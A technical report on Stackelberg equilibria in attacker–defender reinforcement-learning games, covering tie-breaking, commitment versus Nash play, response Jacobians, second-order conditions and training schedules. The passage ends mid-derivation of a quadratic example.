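# Stackelberg equilibria between attackers and defenders in reinforcement learning, and the first-order methods that look for them

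## The players, the order of play and the equilibrium

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the response that serves its own interests best. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will respond this way, and the follower's response. Security researchers use the concept to model contests between a defender and an attacker because the defender usually has to put a defence in place before anyone attacks it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, both players can be neural networks with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters. Researchers cannot find the equilibrium of such a game by listing and comparing strategies, so they look for it with first-order methods. These algorithms follow the gradient,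 the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a player's reward fastest.

Stackelberg equilibria are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described two firms that compete on quantity, one of which moves first. In the older Cournot model, both firms choose simultaneously. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) notes that a firm can do significantly better than in that model by committing early. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm brought the subject into computer science in 2006, when they studied how hard it is to compute the best strategy to commit to. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the setting to leaders who can also commit to payments that depend on the outcome. Much of the interest came from security work. *Stackelberg vs. Nash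 in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two deployed systems, ARMOR, which helps police place checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS, which assigns armed air marshals to US flights.

### The game

A two-player Markov game, also called a stochastic game, has a set of states and a set of actions for each player, the defender and the attacker. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the defender takes action a and the attacker takes action b in state s. The reward functions r_D and r_A give the defender's and the attacker's rewards at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

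*Strategic adversarial analysis of a game theory security model* (Wong, 2025) gives a small example. The defender owns a network whose nodes each produce some value, which reaches the defender only along unbroken paths. The defender reinforces a few nodes within a budget. The attacker then looks at the network and chooses nodes to attack, and any attacked node without reinforcement blocks all the value that would have flowed through it. The state is the condition of the network. The defender's reward is the value that still arrives, and the attacker's reward is the negative of that value. On a random network of thirty nodes, Wong's trained defender secured three nodes whose loss would have cut every path, but the trained attacker still disabled a large part of the rest.

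A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Write π_θ for the defender's policy, with parameters θ, and let φ stand for the attacker's parameters. The defender's return is the expected discounted sum of its rewards when the two policies meet:

J_D(θ, φ) = E[ r_D(s₀, a₀, b₀) + γ r_D(s₁, a₁, b₁) + γ² r_D(s₂, a₂, b₂) + … ]

The attacker's return J_A(θ, φ) is the same expression with r_A in place of r_D.

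Policy-gradient methods raise a return without any formula for the environment. The player runs many episodes, records which actions came up and what total reward followed, and shifts its parameters so that actions from high-reward episodes become more probable. For the defender the estimate rests on the identity

∇_θ J_D = E[ G · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where G is the discounted reward of the whole episode. The transition rule and the attacker's policy drop out of the derivative because neither depends on θ. That holds only while the attacker stands still, though. If the attacker retrains whenever θ changes, then φ depends on θ after all, and this gradient leaves out part of the effect.

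How far the players' interests conflict also matters. Wong's game is zero-sum, since r_A = −r_D. Strictly competitive games are a slightly wider class, in which r_A = −c·r_D + d for constants c > 0 and d. Over an infinite horizon the attacker's return is then −c·J_D + d/(1 − γ), so the attacker still does best by minimising the defender's return. In a general-sum game, the two rewards need not be related in this way. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that deployed security games are not zero-sum, because an attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack, or its propaganda value, and the defender may care little about either. In machine learning, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, observe that adversarial training problems often become general-sum when designers add regularisation terms or other helpful extras to one player's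 objective.

### Best responses and two equilibria

The attacker's best responses to a defence θ are the policies that maximise its return while θ stays fixed:

BR(θ) = argmax over φ of J_A(θ, φ)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ, φ) in which each policy is a best response to the other. No θ′ gives the defender more than J_D(θ, φ) against φ, and no φ′ gives the attacker more than J_A(θ, φ) against θ. The definition does not include an order of play.

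The Stackelberg equilibrium nests one maximisation inside another:

maximise J_D(θ, φ) over θ, subject to φ ∈ BR(θ)

At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender judges each candidate defence θ against the attack that θ would provoke, whereas at a Nash equilibrium it judges every θ against the current attack. In both definitions the strategies are whole policies, not single actions, as *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) stresses for Markov games.

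### A worked example

A game with four outcomes is enough to separate the two equilibria. In each cell the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader: Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) work through this game in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* and call it a common example. The game comes from Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 paper, where each of the leader's payoffs is 1 higher. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the 2006 payoffs, so it gets 3.5 instead of the 2.5 in the table above.

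Suppose the players move at the same time. Top gives the leader a higher payoff than Bottom whatever the follower does (1 against 0, or 3 against 2), so the leader plays Top. The follower can work this out and plays Left. (Top, Left) is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 1.

Now suppose the leader commits to Bottom and the follower can see this. The follower prefers Right, which pays it 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 2. The commitment must be binding. As Conitzer notes, a leader who announced Bottom but could still change would switch to Top to gain one more unit, and a follower who foresaw this would play Left.

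The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. Let p be the probability that the leader plays Top. The follower earns p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it plays Right when p is below 1/2. The leader then earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is 2.49 at p = 0.49 and 2.499 at p = 0.499. When p is above 1/2, the follower switches to Left and the leader's payoff falls to p. At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays Right but only 0.5 if the follower plays Left.

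The definition therefore needs a rule for ties. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) sets out the two usual ones. Among its best responses, the follower picks the one that is best for the leader under the strong, or optimistic, convention and the one that is worst for the leader under the weak, or pessimistic, convention. Under the strong convention, the even mixture is optimal and gives the leader 2.5. Under the weak convention, the leader can get arbitrarily close to 2.5 but never reach it, so no optimal commitment exists.

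Korzhyk and colleagues defend the odd-sounding assumption that an attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. They argue that the defender can generally shift its strategy a little so that the attacker strictly prefers the reply the defender wants, and that the assumption is there only to make the optimum well defined. In this game, choosing p = 0.499 lowers the leader's payoff by a thousandth of a unit. The machine-learning literature often makes the more cautious assumption. Fiez and colleagues, for example, define the equilibrium by whichever of the follower's best responses is worst for the leader. Under either rule, the leader's payoff drops sharply just past the best commitment, so a leader who aims for p = 1/2 but plays 0.51 gets a payoff of 0.51. A defender who has slightly misjudged the attacker's payoffs can make this mistake.

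Conitzer and Korzhyk describe an exact method for finite games like this one. For each follower action, it solves a linear program to find the mixture that maximises the leader's payoff while keeping that action a best response. For Right, the problem is to maximise 2 + p with p ≤ 1/2, which gives 2.5. For Left, it is to maximise p with p ≥ 1/2, which gives 1. The leader chooses the mixture with the larger payoff. The computation grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table, whereas nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game. But the method needs the table, and an attacker whose strategy is a neural network has no short list of actions to go through, so the search has to use gradients instead.

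### How commitment compares with Nash play

The leader's gain in the example fits a general pattern. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapts a textbook result of Başar and Olsder to two policies with continuous parameters: if the follower has exactly one best response to every leader policy, then the leader's Stackelberg return is at least as high as its return at any Nash equilibrium. This is because the leader can always commit to its own half of a Nash equilibrium. The follower's half is its only best response to that commitment, so the follower plays it and the leader gets its Nash return. The leader's best commitment therefore returns at least as much.

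This argument depends on the follower having a unique best response. Suppose the leader has one action and the follower has two. Both of the follower's actions give the follower the same payoff, but one gives the leader 0 and the other gives the leader 1. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the leader's best Nash payoff is 1, but a pessimistic follower, who breaks ties against the leader, gives it 0. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the result also holds without uniqueness under strong tie-breaking, where the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) assumes neither uniqueness nor strong tie-breaking. It shows that in a finite game with mixed strategies, the leader's possible payoffs form an interval that is at least as good as the set of its Nash payoffs. The published version, *Leadership games with convex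 strategy sets*, adds that most of the conclusions fail with three or more players.

Commitment can also settle which equilibrium the players reach. Gerstgrasser and Parkes give the example of two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium. If one friend commits to a restaurant first, the only equilibrium left is to meet at that friend's favourite.

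Some commitments are still bad for the leader. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who commits to rock and lets the opponent know. The guarantee covers the best commitment from a set that includes the leader's Nash strategy, which in rock-paper-scissors is playing each move with equal probability.

### Who leads, and what the follower must see

A deployed defence can be treated as the leader because it is set before the attacker responds. Huang and colleagues argue that a reinforcement-learning policy is naturally a leader, since its developers train and release it before it meets the conditions or opponents it will face. They fault earlier work on adversarial training for using the Nash equilibrium, which ignores this order. In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026), a game ranger commits to a patrol strategy based on a forecast of where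 the elephants are. In the worst case, the poachers know both the strategy and the elephants' actual locations.

Fixing the defence also simplifies the attacker's task a great deal. With θ fixed, the defender's random choices are just another source of chance in the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary one-player problem with transition rule

P_θ(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a π_θ(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

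Once the defender has fixed its policy, the attacker faces a one-player problem that any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender fixes a configuration and the attacker maximizes its chance of reaching its target. The defender picks the configuration that makes this maximum chance smallest. In *Timing-Aware Two-Player Stochastic Games with Self-Triggered Control* (2025), the defender announces a policy for rotating its network configuration, for instance by changing addresses. An attacker who has read the policy still has to spend time on a scan, and the best rotation makes the results worthless just as the scan finishes. Here the defender loses little by being predictable, since it has already allowed for what the attacker will do with the knowledge.

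The attacker also needs to know less in a Stackelberg game than in a simultaneous one. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a follower needs only the leader's strategy and its own payoffs. In a simultaneous game, the attacker would also need the defender's payoffs to predict what the defender will do. The Stackelberg defender, however, must know the attacker's payoffs, which is hard when several kinds of attacker are possible.

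Sometimes the attacker moves first. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Link Reconfiguration to Reduce Malicious Input Controllability* (2026) studies a network in which the attacker compromises a node and the defender, who sees which one, then chooses a link to reconfigure. The attacker maximises the damage that remains after the defender's best reconfiguration. The attacker also moves first in phishing, where the email arrives before anyone decides whether to trust it, and in a conversation with a language model, where the user's message precedes the reply. The follower is the side that can still change its strategy after learning the other's. A company that has shipped a model and cannot soon retrain it is therefore the leader, even if the attacker makes the first move in each conversation.

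What the follower sees matters as much as when it moves. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* states that a player can be a leader only if a follower can observe its policy. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that in practice followers more often see a realised action than the probabilities behind it. In the 2x2 game, this difference changes the leader's payoff. If the follower learns only the probabilities before it moves, the even mixture gives the leader 2.5. If the follower sees the drawn row first, it answers Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and the same mixture gives the leader an average of only 1.5. The leader then does best by always playing Bottom, which gives it 2. Wong's attacker sees which nodes the defender has reinforced, so the defender would gain nothing by randomising.

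A learning attacker does not need the defender's parameters. Gerstgrasser and Parkes distinguish algorithms that read the leader's parameters from those with query access, which only give the leader's policy observations and record its actions. Reinforcement learning needs only query access, so anyone who can interact with a deployed policy often enough can train a response to it, even if the weights stay secret.

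Some attackers cannot or will not watch the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues give undercover officers as an example of a defence that is hard to observe, and concede that a simultaneous game may then fit better. They study security games in which the attacker picks one target, and covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They show that if any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, then every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, so it is a sound choice whether or not the attacker is watching. In their experiments, Stackelberg strategies were almost always still Nash strategies when that condition on resources failed, but this was untrue in a relatively large number of games where the attacker could hit several targets at the same time.

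### Zero-sum games and neural networks

In a zero-sum game the nested problem becomes max over θ of min over φ of J_D(θ, φ). Ties among the attacker's best responses no longer matter, because they all leave the defender with the same return. For finite games with mixed strategies, the order of max and min doesn't change the value, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, so the defender can guarantee itself the same return whether it moves first or second. The defender's Nash and Stackelberg strategies then coincide, as Conitzer explains, and committing to the best mixture neither helps nor hurts. The theorem extends to continuous strategies when J_D is concave in θ and convex in φ.

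Neural networks break those conditions because the return is generally neither convex nor concave in their weights. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) stress that for such functions the order of play generally affects the value. Their example is a sine function, written in this report's notation as J_D = sin(θ + φ), which the defender wants high and the attacker wants low. Whoever moves second can set the sum to anything, so the return is −1 if the defender commits first and 1 if the attacker does. No pair of parameters is a Nash equilibrium, because at every pair at least one player could do better by changing its own parameter. A Stackelberg equilibrium does exist, and Jin and colleagues prove that one always does when the return is continuous and the parameters range over closed and bounded sets.

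If a zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium, its value equals the Stackelberg value, as long as both equilibria range over the same parameters, because a Nash equilibrium makes the value the same whichever player moves first. When the value depends on who moves first, the game has no Nash equilibrium in the parameters, so a method that searches for one cannot find it.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that a finite, discounted zero-sum Markov game has a single value when the players may use every possible policy, even though the return is not concave in those policies. Non-concavity alone therefore does not create a gap between the values of moving first and moving second. But a network of fixed size can represent only some policies, and the ones that would close the gap may be missing. Rock-paper-scissors has a gap for the same reason if the players may not randomise, because the second mover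 always wins.

A point can also be a Stackelberg equilibrium without being a Nash equilibrium, which matters for algorithms that use only local information. Jin and colleagues give a quadratic example that becomes J_D = θ² − 5θφ + φ² when the defender maximises. The point θ = φ = 0 is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the attacker keeps φ = 0, the defender's return is θ² and any move away from θ = 0 improves it. But the attacker's best response to θ is φ = 5θ/2, which makes the defender's return −5.25θ². This is largest at θ = 0, so the point is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the defender moving first.

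## Conditions that gradients must satisfy at an equilibrium

The quadratic game above was easy to solve because the attacker's best response had a formula, which a neural network attacker's does not. A training program can only estimate how each return changes with small changes in the parameters, so researchers need conditions on derivatives that they can check at a single point (θ, φ). The first of these are conditions on gradients. In strictly competitive games, they are the same for Nash and Stackelberg equilibria, and only the conditions on second derivatives differ.

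### The total derivative

Fix a defence θ. If φ is a best response in the interior of the attacker's parameter space, then

∇_φ J_A(θ, φ) = 0,

because otherwise a small step along the gradient would raise the attacker's return.

The defender's condition is more complicated because the attack changes with the defence. Suppose that for every defence near θ the attacker has a single best response r(θ), which varies smoothly. The defender's return from committing to θ is then

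V(θ) = J_D(θ, r(θ)),

and at an interior maximum the gradient of V is zero. By the chain rule,

∇V(θ) = ∇_θ J_D + Dr(θ)ᵀ ∇_φ J_D,

where both gradients on the right are taken at φ = r(θ). This is the total derivative of the defender's return. The direct term, ∇_θ J_D, is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the attacker as fixed. The response term, Dr(θ)ᵀ ∇_φ J_D, accounts for the attacker's new best response. Dr(θ) is the response Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each attacker parameter and a column for each defender parameter. Its entries are the rates at which the best response shifts as the defence changes.

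It is possible to compute Dr without a formula for r. The attacker's gradient is zero at r(θ) for every nearby θ, so the derivative of that gradient with respect to θ is zero as well:

∇²_φθ J_A + ∇²_φφ J_A · Dr(θ) = 0

Here ∇²_φφ J_A is the attacker's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to its own parameters, and ∇²_φθ J_A holds the mixed second derivatives. Solving for Dr gives

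Dr(θ) = −(∇²_φφ J_A)⁻¹ ∇²_φθ J_A.

The implicit function theorem justifies this step if J_A is twice continuously differentiable and the Hessian has an inverse. Under those conditions, exactly one smooth family of zero-gradient attacks passes through the point. Fiez and colleagues substitute the result into the chain rule to get the leader's full gradient:

∇V = ∇_θ J_D − (∇²_φθ J_A)ᵀ (∇²_φφ J_A)⁻¹ ∇_φ J_D

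A small general-sum game shows the effect of the response term. Let θ be the defender's spending on tracing attackers and φ the attacker's effort, with J_D = −φ − θ² and J_A = (1 − θ)φ − ½φ². Tracing makes effort less rewarding for the attacker but does not reduce the damage from a given amount of effort. The attacker's gradient is 1 − θ − φ, so its best response is φ = 1 − θ and Dr = −1. The defender's direct term is −2θ, which leaves out the benefit of deterrence. A defender who followed it alone would spend nothing and reach the Nash equilibrium, θ = 0 and φ = 1, with a return of −1. The response term is (−1)·(−1) = 1, which makes the total derivative 1 − 2θ. This is zero at θ = ½, where the attacker's effort falls to ½ and the defender's return rises to −0.75.

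The same formula applies to any leader and follower that learn by gradients. Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, use it inside a single learning algorithm, where an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. In their one-step example, the true reward is −θ²/5, the actor maximises the critic's estimate wθ, and the critic chooses w to minimise the squared error (wθ + θ²/5)². The critic's best response is w = −θ/5, where the direct term and the response term are both −θ/5. Their sum is −2θ/5, the slope of the true reward, so the direct term alone gives half the correct slope. The formula fails at the equilibrium, θ = 0, because the critic's error there does not depend on w, so its second derivative with respect to w, 2θ², is zero and has no inverse.

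### Why the response term vanishes when rewards are opposed

In a strictly competitive game, J_A equals −c·J_D plus a constant, with c > 0. At the attacker's best response, therefore,

∇_φ J_D = −(1/c) ∇_φ J_A = 0,

and the response term is zero whatever the response Jacobian is. The attacker still moves when the defence changes. But it was already at the lowest point of J_D that it could find, and near a minimum a small move of size s changes J_D only by something of order s².

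Under strict competitiveness, the defender can let the attacker train to a best response and then take an ordinary policy-gradient step. This saves a great deal of computation, because the Hessian in the general formula would have a trillion entries for an attacker with a million parameters. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes strict competitiveness so that the defender's gradient can be estimated without inverting a Hessian. The paper designs a defence for federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data.

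The cancellation requires an attacker that has finished training. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*, keep the response term in zero-sum robotics games, such as one between a hopping robot and an adversary that pushes its foot. In a zero-sum game with J = J_D, the term is

−∇²_θφ J (∇²_φφ J)⁻¹ ∇_φ J.

The last factor is zero once the follower has reached a best response, so the response term can change the leader's gradient only while the follower is still learning. During that time, the term corrects the gradient for the move that would take the follower to its best response. The Newton step −(∇²_φφ J)⁻¹ ∇_φ J estimates that move.

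Danskin's theorem gives the same result without the attacker's Hessian. It concerns the worst case V(θ) = min over φ of J_D(θ, φ), and it requires the set of possible attacks to be closed and bounded, and both J_D and ∇_θ J_D to be continuous in θ and φ together. J_D need not be concave in θ or convex in φ. In the form used by Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, converted to a defender who maximises, the theorem states that V has a slope in every direction t:

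slope of V along t = min over φ in BR(θ) of ∇_θ J_D(θ, φ) · t

If the attacker has only one best response φ*, this reduces to ∇V(θ) = ∇_θ J_D(θ, φ*), the direct term alone.

V can have a kink where two best responses tie. Jin and colleagues give an example that, rewritten for a maximising defender, is J_D = cos φ − 0.2θφ, with φ between −2π and 2π. At θ = 0, the attacks φ = π and φ = −π are equally damaging, and each leaves the defender with −1. Raising θ makes the first attack more damaging, and lowering θ does the same for the second. Close to zero, V(θ) is about −1 − 0.63|θ|, so θ = 0 is the best commitment. Yet the defender's gradient there is nonzero against both attacks, at −0.63 for φ = π and 0.63 for φ = −π.

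Ties between threats are likely in security, because a defender who keeps shifting effort towards the worst threat tends to make the leading threats equally bad. A gradient computed against only one of them then points away from the equilibrium. The gradient conditions below apply to equilibria without such ties.

### The same gradients for Nash and Stackelberg

For a strictly competitive game with a single best response, the first-order conditions for a Stackelberg equilibrium are

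∇_θ J_D = 0 and ∇_φ J_A = 0.

A Nash equilibrium in the interior must satisfy the same conditions. Jin and colleagues prove that local Nash and local Stackelberg equilibria both satisfy them. The conditions also stay the same if the leader and the follower swap roles.

In the sine game from the previous section, the gradients are zero both where the return is −1, the outcome when the defender leads, and where it is 1, the outcome when the attacker leads. A program therefore cannot distinguish these outcomes using the gradients alone. In the tracing game, by contrast, the rewards are not opposed, and the first-order conditions give θ = ½ when the defender leads but θ = 0 for a Nash equilibrium.

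### Second derivatives and the order of play

Take a zero-sum game and write J for J_D. Near a point with a unique, smooth best response, ∇V(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ, r(θ)). Differentiating once more and substituting for Dr gives

∇²V = ∇²_θθ J − ∇²_θφ J (∇²_φφ J)⁻¹ ∇²_φθ J.

The right-hand side is a Schur complement. It is the curvature of the defender's return when the attacker re-optimises as θ changes, whereas ∇²_θθ J is the curvature with the attacker fixed.

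A symmetric matrix is negative definite if the function it describes curves downward in every direction, and positive definite if it curves upward in every direction. When both gradients are zero, the following conditions are sufficient for each kind of local equilibrium.

| Equilibrium | Condition on the attacker's side | Condition on the defender's side |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | ∇²_φφ J positive definite | ∇²_θθ J negative definite |
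| Stackelberg, defender leads | ∇²_φφ J positive definite | ∇²_θθ J − ∇²_θφ J (∇²_φφ J)⁻¹ ∇²_φθ J negative definite |
| Stackelberg, attacker leads | ∇²_φφ J − ∇²_φθ J (∇²_θθ J)⁻¹ ∇²_θφ J positive definite | ∇²_θθ J negative definite |

The follower's condition always involves only its own curvature, while the leader's also includes the follower's reaction. The necessary conditions are slightly weaker than the sufficient ones. If the follower's Hessian is invertible, they allow the leader's Schur complement to have zero curvature in some directions, but not curvature of the wrong sign.

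Any point that meets the Nash conditions also meets the Stackelberg conditions, whichever player leads. When ∇²_φφ J is positive definite, the matrix subtracted in the defender's Schur complement has no negative eigenvalues, so subtracting it cannot reduce the return's downward curvature. Fiez et al. and Jin et al. proved versions of this result at about the same time. A point can meet the Stackelberg conditions without meeting the Nash conditions, as in the game θ² − 5θφ + φ² from the previous section.

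### A worked example

Consider the zero-sum game

J = ½θ² + 2θφ + ½φ²,

which the defender maximises and the attacker minimises. The gradients are ∇_θ J = θ + 2φ and ∇_φ J = 2θ + φ, and both are zero only at (0, 0).

For a fixed θ, J curves upward in φ, so the attacker has a unique best response, φ = −2θ. The response Jacobian is therefore −2. Substituting gives the defender's value:

V(θ) = ½θ² − 4θ² + 2θ² = −1.5θ²

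The function −1.5θ² is largest at θ = 0, so (0, 0) is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the defender leading. The Schur complement is 1 − 2·1·2 = −3, which matches the function's second derivative.

This point isn't a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason as in the earlier quadratic game. The defender would earn 0.5 by moving to θ = 1 if the attacker stayed at φ = 0, but the attacker would respond with φ = −2, reducing the defender's return to −1.5.

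The two derivatives of the defender's return also differ away from the equilibrium. The direct term is θ + 2φ, so even its sign depends on where the attacker happens to be. The total derivative is

θ + 2φ − 2(2θ + φ) = −3θ,

which points back towards zero for every φ. The difference matters for training, where a defender who follows the direct term needs an attacker that learns fast enough.

If the coefficient 2 is replaced with a number k, the point (0, 0) still has zero gradients, and the Schur complement becomes 1 − k². If k is greater than 1 or less than −1, the defender's value has its maximum at zero, as before. For k = ½, the value is 0.375θ², so θ = 0 is the worst commitment the defender can make. The gradients at (0, 0) and each player's own second derivatives are the same for k = 2 and k = ½. Only the mixed derivative k, which describes the interaction between the players, determines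 whether θ = 0 is the defender's best or worst commitment in these two games.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in unconstrained quadratic zero-sum games, every local Stackelberg point is also a global one. This makes quadratic games convenient, but they are unrepresentative because the result fails for other functions. Points that are Stackelberg but not Nash also occur in non-quadratic games. Fiez and colleagues plot a smooth game with an exponential factor in which ordinary gradient training settles at two such points.

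### Two definitions of a local equilibrium

Fiez and colleagues turn these conditions into a definition that also covers general-sum games. Zheng and colleagues write out all four of its requirements. Converted to players who maximise, a pair (θ, φ) is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if

∇V = 0, ∇_φ J_A = 0, ∇²V is negative definite, and ∇²_φφ J_A is negative definite.

The second pair of conditions makes θ a strict local maximum of the defender's value and φ a strict local best response. In a general-sum game, ∇²V also includes the derivative of the response Jacobian, which involves third derivatives of J_A. In a strictly competitive game, this derivative is multiplied by ∇_φ J_D, which is zero, so only the Schur complement remains.

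Jin and colleagues start from the zero-sum game instead and use no derivatives at all. A pair (θ*, φ*) is a local minimax point if there is a distance δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to zero as δ does, such that for every δ up to δ₀

min over φ′ within h(δ) of φ* of J(θ, φ′) ≤ J(θ*, φ*) ≤ J(θ*, φ)

for all θ and φ within δ of θ* and φ*. The right-hand inequality makes φ* a local best response. The left-hand one means that after any small change of defence, the attacker has a nearby reply that leaves the defender no better off.

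The function h allows the attacker to move much further than the defender. Zhang and colleagues analyse a game where this is useful, J = θ² − θφ³ after conversion. At (0, 0) the attacker's second derivative is zero, so the differential definition does not apply. If the defender moves to θ, the attacker can cancel the gain by moving a distance |θ|^(1/3). For θ = 0.001 that distance is 0.1, a hundred times the defender's move. The distance still shrinks to zero with θ, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

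When the attacker's Hessian is invertible, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game is the same as what Jin and colleagues call a strict local minimax point. They criticise the differential definition for implicitly assuming invertibility.

The criticism is a serious one for neural networks. Many policies end in a softmax, a function that turns one score per action into probabilities and gives the same probabilities if every score rises by the same amount. Raising all the output biases equally therefore changes neither the policy nor the return. Because the return is flat in that direction, its Hessian has no inverse, and a network of this kind can't satisfy the strict conditions at any setting of its parameters. In practice, Yang and colleagues handle ill-behaved Hessians by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting.

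The local minimax definition avoids this difficulty, but Jin and colleagues show that a smooth game on a closed and bounded domain may have no local minimax point, even though a global Stackelberg equilibrium exists.

### Approximate first-order equilibria

Training stops when the gradients are small, since they are rarely exactly zero. Proofs about training therefore need an approximate condition, preferably one that also works when the parameters have limits. Li and colleagues define one for a game with several attack types. With a single type and a fixed defence, a pair (θ*, φ*) is an ε-first-order equilibrium if

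∇_θ J_D(θ*, φ*) · (θ − θ*) ≤ ε for every allowed θ within distance 1 of θ*, and

∇_φ J_A(θ*, φ*) · (φ − φ*) ≤ ε for every allowed φ within distance 1 of φ*.

These conditions mean that, to first order, neither player can gain more than ε by moving its parameters a distance of at most 1. If the parameters are unconstrained, the steepest step is along the gradient, and the conditions reduce to ‖∇_θ J_D‖ ≤ ε and ‖∇_φ J_A‖ ≤ ε.

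The unit-ball form matters when an optimum lies on the boundary of the parameter set, because the gradient there may not be zero. For example, if J_D = θ and θ must lie between 0 and 1, the best choice is θ = 1, where the gradient is 1. Every allowed move lowers θ, so the product in the first condition is never positive and θ = 1 satisfies that condition with ε = 0. Zhang and colleagues show that every local minimax point satisfies this ε = 0 version when the parameter sets are closed and convex.

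At least one such point exists whenever the parameter sets are closed, bounded and convex. Li and colleagues prove this by adding a penalty for moving away from a given pair of parameters, strong enough to make each player's problem concave. They let both players respond to that pair simultaneously, then use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some pair is its own response. The penalty has zero gradient at that pair, so the original gradients meet the conditions. Existence is guaranteed because the condition is so weak. Apart from its name, the condition is not specific to Stackelberg games, and neither player leads at any step of the proof.

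The definition leaves out curvature, as its designers acknowledge. In the quadratic game with k = ½, the point (0, 0) satisfies the definition with ε = 0, although θ = 0 is the defender's worst commitment. The definition also leaves out the response term, and this omission is harmless only if the game is strictly competitive. In the tracing game, the Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition but the Stackelberg equilibrium does not, because the direct term there is −1.

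A small gradient does not guarantee a nearly optimal attack. Suppose an attacker has two actions, with rewards 0 and 1, and one parameter, the difference between their softmax scores. If it plays the better action with probability p, the gradient of its expected reward is p(1 − p). At p = 0.001 the gradient is below 0.001, so the attacker satisfies the gradient condition with ε = 0.001 while earning a thousandth of the maximum reward. Li and colleagues rule out such cases by separately assuming the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which bounds the gap between the attacker's reward and the optimum by a multiple of the squared gradient.

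Without that assumption, the attacker can also settle on the wrong attack. In the cosine game at θ = 1, the attacker's gradient is zero at the local best responses φ ≈ 3.34 and φ ≈ −2.94, which leave the defender with −1.65 and −0.39 respectively. Against the weaker attack, the defender's gradient is 0.59 and points towards larger θ, although the best commitment is θ = 0. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that finding the attacker's global best response is NP-hard, and that accepting a local one changes what counts as optimal for the leader.

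## Inner and outer loops, and why the attacker must learn faster

In a strictly competitive game, the defender can follow its plain policy gradient once the attacker has reached a best response. Reaching one can take many updates, each with fresh episodes, so training programs rarely train the attacker that far. They differ in how much they train the attacker between defender updates, which can determine whether the two players settle at the equilibrium, circle it or move away from it.

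### Four schedules

In the pseudocode below, a and b are the defender's and the attacker's step sizes, and g_D and g_A are estimates of ∇_θ J_D and ∇_φ J_A from a batch of episodes played with the current θ and φ.

```
SIMULTANEOUS UPDATES
repeat:
    play one batch and estimate g_D and g_A from it
    θ ← θ + a·g_D    and    φ ← φ + a·g_A

ALTERNATING BLOCKS
repeat:
    N_D times: play one batch, then θ ← θ + a·g_D   (φ fixed)
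    N_A times: play one batch, then φ ← φ + b·g_A   (θ fixed)

TWO LEARNING RATES
repeat:
    play one batch and estimate g_D and g_A from it
    θ ← θ + a·g_D    and    φ ← φ + b·g_A,   with b > a

FULL INNER LOOP
repeat:
    choose a starting attack φ
    n times: play one batch, then φ ← φ + b·g_A     (θ fixed)
    play one batch, then θ ← θ + a·g_D              (φ fixed)
```

Simultaneous updates and two learning rates need only one batch per round, because both players can learn from the same episodes. A round of alternating blocks takes N_D + N_A batches. A full inner loop uses n + 1 batches each time the defence changes, so with n = 100, a thousand changes take 101,000 batches instead of 1,000.

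### The schedules on a quadratic game

The zero-sum game J = ½θ² + 2θφ + ½φ² from the previous section has a Stackelberg equilibrium at (0, 0) that is not a Nash equilibrium. The defender moves along θ + 2φ and the attacker along −(2θ + φ). With very small simultaneous steps, the players follow the differential equations

dθ/dt = a(θ + 2φ) and dφ/dt = −b(2θ + φ).

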